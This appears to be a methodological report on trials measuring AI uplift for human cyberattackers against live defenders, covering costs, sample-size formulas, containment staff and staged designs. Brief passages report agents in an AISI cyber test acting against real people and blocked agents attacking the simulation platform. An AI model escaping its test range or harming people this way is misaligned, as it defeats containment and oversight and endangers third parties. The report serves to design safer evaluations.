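Case reports have no control group, so researchers have to run a trial to learn how a live defender changes uplift. A trial with live defenders costs more than one on a passive target because organisers have to pay the defenders and their supervisors. It also needs more attackers, since a defender makes success rarer and some defenders are much better than others.

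### What a live defender costs

Model usage costs much less than defenders' time. At the median prices that Help Net Security reports, the 23 successful runs on Zero Energy cost about $6,700 in total. The runs together lasted roughly 650 hours, so two analysts watching throughout would have worked 1,300 hours, which would cost $130,000 at an assumed $100 an hour.

The network is also expensive to build (Zero Energy took five months), but organisers need one whether or not anyone defends it.

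The table gives estimates of the other costs for a trial with 252 human attackers, who each attack for eight hours, as in RAND's trial. Each of the 42 two-person defending teams faces six attackers, one at a time. The number of attackers comes from a calculation below, and the hours are guesses, not published figures.

| Item | Assumption | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders on watch | Two people for each attack | 4,032 |
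| Rehearsal | One day for each defender to learn the network and its tools | 672 |
| Range resets | Two hours after each attack to restore machines, clear alerts and release locked accounts | 504 |
| White team | One person for every three attacks | 672 |
| Containment watch | One person for every six attacks, to make sure that nothing leaves the range | 336 |
| Total | | 6,216 |

At $100 an hour, the total is about $620,000, including $470,000 for the defenders. An undefended trial also needs some resets and supervision, so adding defenders raises the cost by between $470,000 and about $620,000.

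The table leaves out software licences because prices for commercial EDR depend on the contract. Organisers can avoid licence fees by using open-source tools such as Suricata, but analysts who normally use a commercial product would then need more time to rehearse.

Attackers who failed to show up or left early would raise the cost. If people dropped out at the same rate as in the GAMBiT experiments, organisers would have to schedule 384 attackers to get 252 complete results, and could pay defenders for up to 2,100 hours of waiting.

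Having each team watch several attacks at once, as a real SOC might, can save money. But then a noisy attacker can distract the team from a quiet one. If the noisy attacker has AI and the quiet one doesn't, the AI helps the control group, and the trial underestimates uplift.

Organisers of a hacking trial could also save money by hiring students instead of SOC analysts as defenders. *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 experts who had run or were running trials of how AI affects people's performance. One had studied legal work with law students because practising lawyers' time cost too much. However, a hacking trial that did the same would measure uplift against student defenders.

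### Keeping the attack inside the range

The July incident at AISI, in which agents acted against real people during a cyber test, shows why the containment watch is in the table. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes what the institute did next. It paused its riskiest cyber evaluations and made three changes:

- It put tighter controls on internet access.
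- It began to monitor evaluations in real time.
- It reassessed the design of the evaluations and their environments.

Several AISI teams, with help from the NCSC, finished the first phase of this work about two months after AISI's security team noticed the incident, and AISI then resumed most of its evaluations. A similar pause halfway through a defended trial would be very expensive, because the organisers might lose the analysts they had booked.

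Live defenders can make containment harder. An agent they block may attack the simulation platform instead, as in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*. The people monitoring for this need to be separate from the defenders, because monitors can see everything the attacker does and even a casual remark could tell the defenders where to look.

The organisers also have to decide in advance how to count an attack that the containment staff stop. If they drop such attacks from the results, and agents in the AI group cause most of the stops, the two groups are no longer comparable. It would be safer to report the number of stopped attacks in each group and to calculate uplift twice, counting those attacks once as successes and once as failures.

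Internet access requires a difficult compromise. Real attackers have it, and people using a commercial chatbot need at least a connection to its provider. Organisers could allow the AI group only that connection and give both groups local copies of common tools and manuals.

Adding a real cloud service to a range would make it more realistic but would also give an attacker another way out. According to Help Net Security, AISI noted that most organisations rely on cloud services for logins and security tools, so a network that runs entirely on a company's own machines, like Zero Energy, is unusual today.

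### How many attackers a trial needs

Researchers usually plan a trial for 80% power and 5% significance. With 80% power, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the size they assumed, if the effect exists. With 5% significance, it has a 5% chance of reporting an effect when there is none. If p₁ and p₀ are the success rates with and without AI, each group needs about this many people:

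n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀)] ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²

The 7.85 comes from the chosen power and significance. The success rates below are invented.

If 30% of people succeed on a passive target with AI and 10% without it, each group needs 7.85 × 0.30 ÷ 0.04, or about 59 people. If a live defender halves both rates, to 15% and 5%, each group needs 7.85 × 0.175 ÷ 0.01, or about 138. Halving the gap would by itself quadruple the number of people needed, but outcomes vary less when success is rarer, which offsets some of the increase.

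The trials that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their experts had a median of 110 participants. That is nearly enough for the undefended trial in this example, which needs 118, but far too few for the defended one, which needs 276. The trial by Aguirre and colleagues had 157 participants, which would have been enough only without a defender.

#### When each team faces one group

The figure of 138 assumes that one attacker's result tells you nothing about another's. This is false if they face the same defenders, because a strong team stops most of its attackers and a weak team lets most of them through. Suppose that each team meets six attackers, all from the same group, and that outcomes within a team have a correlation of 0.1. This means that about a tenth of the variation in results comes from which team an attacker faced. The number of attackers then has to rise by this factor:

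1 + (6 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.5

Each group now needs about 206 people, and the trial needs 70 defending teams. The correlation of 0.1 is invented, and it implies quite large differences between teams. If attackers with AI succeed 15% of the time on average, their success rate varies between defending teams with a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points.

#### When each team faces both groups

An example with two teams shows how to avoid most of this penalty. A weak team stops a quarter of the attackers who would otherwise succeed, and a strong team stops three quarters:

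| Defending team | Success with AI | Success without AI | Uplift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 22.5% | 7.5% | 15 |
| Strong | 7.5% | 2.5% | 5 |
| Average | 15% | 5% | 10 |

If the AI group faces only the strong defending team and the control group only the weak one, both groups succeed 7.5% of the time and the trial finds no uplift. If the teams are swapped, it finds an uplift of 20 percentage points. If each team faces both groups equally often, the trial gives the correct average of 10 points, apart from chance variation.

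With three attackers from each group per team, the factor becomes approximately:

1 + (3 − 1) × 0.1 − 3 × 0.1 × r

Here r is the correlation between how well a team does against attackers with AI and how well it does against those without. If r is 1, the teams that are good at stopping one group are equally good at stopping the other. The factor is then 0.9, and each group needs about 124 people. Rounding up to whole teams gives the 42 teams and 252 attackers in the cost estimate.

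The benefit shrinks when AI changes which defending teams do well. One team might rely on alerts for repeated failed logins, which catch noisy AI users, while another investigates slowly but thoroughly and catches only unaided attackers. If teams' performance against the two groups is unrelated, r is 0 and each group needs about 165 people. In the unlikely case that the best teams against one group are the worst against the other, r is −1 and the full penalty applies.

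Recruiting more attackers to face the same few defending teams doesn't show whether the results apply to other defenders. A contest with six student teams could measure uplift against those six very precisely and still provide little evidence of uplift against a bank's security operations center.

#### Comparing two uplifts

Organisers who want to know whether the defender changed the uplift need many more participants, because they have to compare the uplift with a defender to the uplift without one. To detect a fall in uplift from 20 points to 10, they would need about 373 people in each of four groups, or nearly 1,500 in total. Only three of the trials that Paskov and colleagues discussed had more than 1,000 participants.

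Larger changes are much easier to detect. In the earlier example of a noisy AI, where a defender reduced uplift from 20 points to about −3, the trial would need roughly 57 people per group to show that uplift had fallen, but about 780 per group to show that uplift with a defender was below zero. In the example of a fast AI, where uplift rose from 5 points to 53, about 15 per group might be enough to show the increase, although the formula is unreliable for groups that small.

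A trial would need fewer participants if each person attacked one defended and one undefended network, because it would compare people with themselves. The order would have to vary between participants, since most people will do better on their second network.

Cheating in the control group would further increase the number of participants needed. The experts warned that control participants can easily get access to AI, and someone a defender has just locked out has a strong reason to ask a chatbot for help. If one in five people in the control group secretly used AI, the group's success rate against live defenders would rise from 5% to 7%, and the trial would need about 236 people per group instead of 138. The experts suggested giving participants restricted laptops and holding an "amnesty" after the trial, when they can admit to cheating without penalty.

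### How much defending teams differ

Cyberbit (2026), a company that sells training exercises for SOC teams, analysed more than 1,600 team exercises and training cycles between January 2025 and June 2026. Median time to detection ranged from 23 to 169 minutes "across organizations and exercise types", so some of the range may reflect the difficulty of the exercises rather than the skill of the teams.

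Even so, differences of this size could have a large effect. In the fast example, the attack takes one hour with AI and six hours without it. Suppose that the attack ends as soon as the defenders detect it and that detection times follow the same kind of distribution as before:

| Median time to detection | Success with AI | Success without AI | Uplift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 minutes | 16% | About 0 | 16 |
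| 169 minutes | 74% | 21% | 54 |

If the AI group faced only the slower defenders and the control group only the faster ones, the measured uplift would be 74 points. If the defenders were swapped, it would be −5 points.

An attack can continue after defenders detect it. Cyberbit's median time to detection was 62 minutes, and the first response took a further 71 minutes. A one-hour attack would usually be over before a typical team responded.

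Cyberbit has a commercial interest in showing that teams vary and that training improves them. Ireland's two teams in Cyber Coalition had different results, which is some independent evidence of variation, but two teams are too few to show how wide the range is. Organisers should therefore measure the variation among their own defenders in a pilot before choosing a sample size.

Cyberbit also reports that, among 199 analysts at 19 organisations, no individual's presence was linked to a large difference in team performance. If that holds in a trial, organisers could replace an analyst who falls ill without changing the team's results much. Replacing someone would be riskier with two-person teams, because it would change half the team.

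### Defenders who change during the trial

In Cyberbit's data, 13 of 18 SOC teams detected attacks faster in later training cycles of matched difficulty. This is weak evidence of learning, because if each team had been equally likely to speed up or slow down, there would still have been about a 5% chance of 13 or more speeding up. The teams also trained between cycles, which a trial's defenders would not do.

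Organisers can still plan for the defenders' learning. Suppose a team of defenders faces one capable attacker a day for six days, and the chance that an attacker gets through falls by 5 points a day, from 60% on the first day to 35% on the sixth. If the three attackers with AI come first, their average chance is 55%, compared with 40% for the three without AI. Alternating the two groups reduces this gap from 15 points to 5. If half of the teams also start with an attacker who has AI and half with one who doesn't, the order gives neither group an advantage on average.

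The experts suggested keeping the groups apart, for example by scheduling them at different times, to stop participants from sharing AI or ideas. But with a live defender, running one group in March and the other in April would give the second group more experienced opponents. It would be better to run both groups each week and keep participants in separate rooms.

Fatigue is harder to balance because it affects fast and slow attackers differently. Defenders might become careless in the seventh hour, when attackers without AI may still be working but those with AI have already finished. Tired defenders would therefore help the control group and reduce the measured uplift, whatever the order of the attacks. Shifts of about four hours would help, although defenders may forget to mention an alert when they hand over.

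Defenders may also guess which attackers have AI. Paskov and colleagues report that researchers usually can't hide AI access from the people using it, though they can hide it from whoever judges the results. Defenders start the trial without knowing who has AI, but it becomes fairly obvious when an attacker tries 40 things in a minute. They may then isolate machines sooner than they otherwise would.

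A real SOC might react in the same way, so this isn't necessarily a bias. But unlike an analyst on an ordinary shift, the trial's defenders know that many of their attackers will have AI. The organisers should at least not tell them the exact share. They can also look at the attacks where defenders guessed wrongly about AI use. If defenders acted sooner against unaided attackers whom they took for AI users, the guess may have affected the response, although those attackers may just have been faster.

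Defenders' effort can also vary. A defender who has easily stopped four novice attackers may be less attentive to the fifth, and one who expects AI-assisted attackers to be more interesting may try harder against them. Organisers could pay the same bonus for containing any attacker while keeping services running, and schedule some days without an attack to discourage false alarms.

The attackers' effort also affects the results. People who hoped to use AI but were assigned to the control group may give up sooner, especially after a defender has removed them from the network. Paying them for each completed step would give them some reason to continue.

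### Five designs

| Design | Question it answers | Realism | Extra cost | Repeatability | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive target only | How much does AI help when nobody interferes? | Resembles an unwatched company | None | High, until models make the task too easy | Stealth has no value |
| Recordings that blind analysts judge later | How soon would somebody have noticed the attack? | Human attackers, but no interruptions | Reviewing time | High, since new analysts can judge old recordings | Attackers never have to react |
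| Automated protection with fixed rules | Does AI help people get past security software? | Resembles a company with good software and no SOC | Licences and resets | High, if the software doesn't change | The rules may suit one group's methods |
| AI agent as a standard defender | How does AI change success against a responsive opponent that is similar for everyone? | Responds, but can make mistakes that people wouldn't | Model usage and engineering | Fairly high, if the organisers keep the same model | One model's weaknesses affect every result |
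| Human blue team facing both groups | How does AI change success against defenders like these? | Highest | Thousands of staff hours | Low | Learning, fatigue and guesses about AI |

Recordings can take a lot of analyst time to review. Watching all 118 eight-hour recordings from the undefended example at the original speed would take one analyst 944 hours. Organisers can have a random sample reviewed instead, and analysts can stop watching a recording once they have declared an intrusion, unless they also have to reconstruct the attack.

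Automated protection is a good choice for trials that represent the many companies that buy security software and have nobody to watch it. But virtual machines may not support everything that a real network runs, as AISI found with some Windows protections on Zero Energy. Physical machines, which the Tularosa study used, would probably avoid this problem, but they cost more and take longer to reset.

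An AI defender is cheap enough to use against every participant. At $6.41 a session, the highest price that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report for a central defender, 276 sessions would cost less than $1,800. Organisers can also add a fixed delay before each response, which is hard to do exactly with human analysts, and repeat the trial with a different delay to learn how uplift depends on the defender's speed.

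If every attacker faces a fresh copy of the same agent, the data contain no differences between defenders, so the estimate of uplift may look more certain than it is. The estimate is precise only for that agent, and a different model might be much better at noticing stolen passwords. Using two unrelated models, each against half of the attackers from both groups, would give some indication of how much the result depends on the model.

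The model also has to stay the same during a trial. One expert told Paskov and colleagues that a model had started to refuse more requests after an update, and that the old version was no longer available. Organisers can avoid this problem by using an open-weight model, which they can download and keep. Such a model may be only four to six months behind the frontier, according to an AISI estimate cited by Peter Haigh of the NCSC and reported by Help Net Security.

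### A staged design

A trial can combine these designs and use human defenders for only some of its attackers:

1. **Pilot.** AI agents attack the range, with and without an AI defender. An expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed suggested using agents in this way to test a study before recruiting people. It could reveal faults like the one in Zero Energy's router, as well as routes out of the range. The agents' success rates should not count as results, because people may attack differently.
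2. **Undefended condition.** About 118 people, half of them with AI, attack a passive target. The organisers record everything, and blind analysts judge a random sample. If almost nobody with AI succeeds, the trial can stop here, because defended uplift is then unlikely to be large.
3. **AI defender.** Another 276 people attack the same network, or one of matched difficulty, against a standard AI defender with a fixed response delay.
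4. **Human defenders.** During the same weeks as the third stage, 72 people face 12 two-person teams. Each team meets three attackers with AI and three without, in a balanced order. The organisers decide by lot who faces people and who faces the AI defender, so that the results are comparable.

The human defenders in this design work about 1,340 hours, including rehearsal, compared with 4,700 if they faced all 252 attackers in the cost estimate. At $100 an hour, that saves about $336,000. The overall saving is somewhat smaller because the third and fourth stages together need 96 more attackers than the 252-attacker trial, which adds 768 hours of attackers' time.

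With only 36 attackers in each group, the human stage can't measure a modest uplift. If the true success rates were 15% and 5%, the estimated uplift would have a margin of error of about 13 points. The stage could detect a jump of 50 points, as in the fast example. It would also provide 72 attacks for comparing how quickly the human teams and the AI defender detect and contain them.

If the human teams and the AI defender take similar times to contain an attacker, the larger AI-defender result is a more believable guide to human defence. If the human teams take two hours and the AI defender takes 20 minutes, the organisers can repeat part of the third stage with a longer delay. They should also compare what the defenders did, because two equally fast defenders can leave different passwords working.

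Reserving the human teams for people who had already succeeded in the undefended stage would break the random assignment, even though attackers who can't finish the task reveal little about a defender. If 30% succeeded with AI and 10% without it, the successful people in the control group would probably be more skilled than those in the AI group, and the comparison would underestimate uplift.

Organisers who want more capable attackers in the human stage should select them with a skills test before anyone receives AI. The result would then apply only to skilled attackers. Novices, who Aguirre and colleagues thought might benefit most from AI, would need a separate trial.
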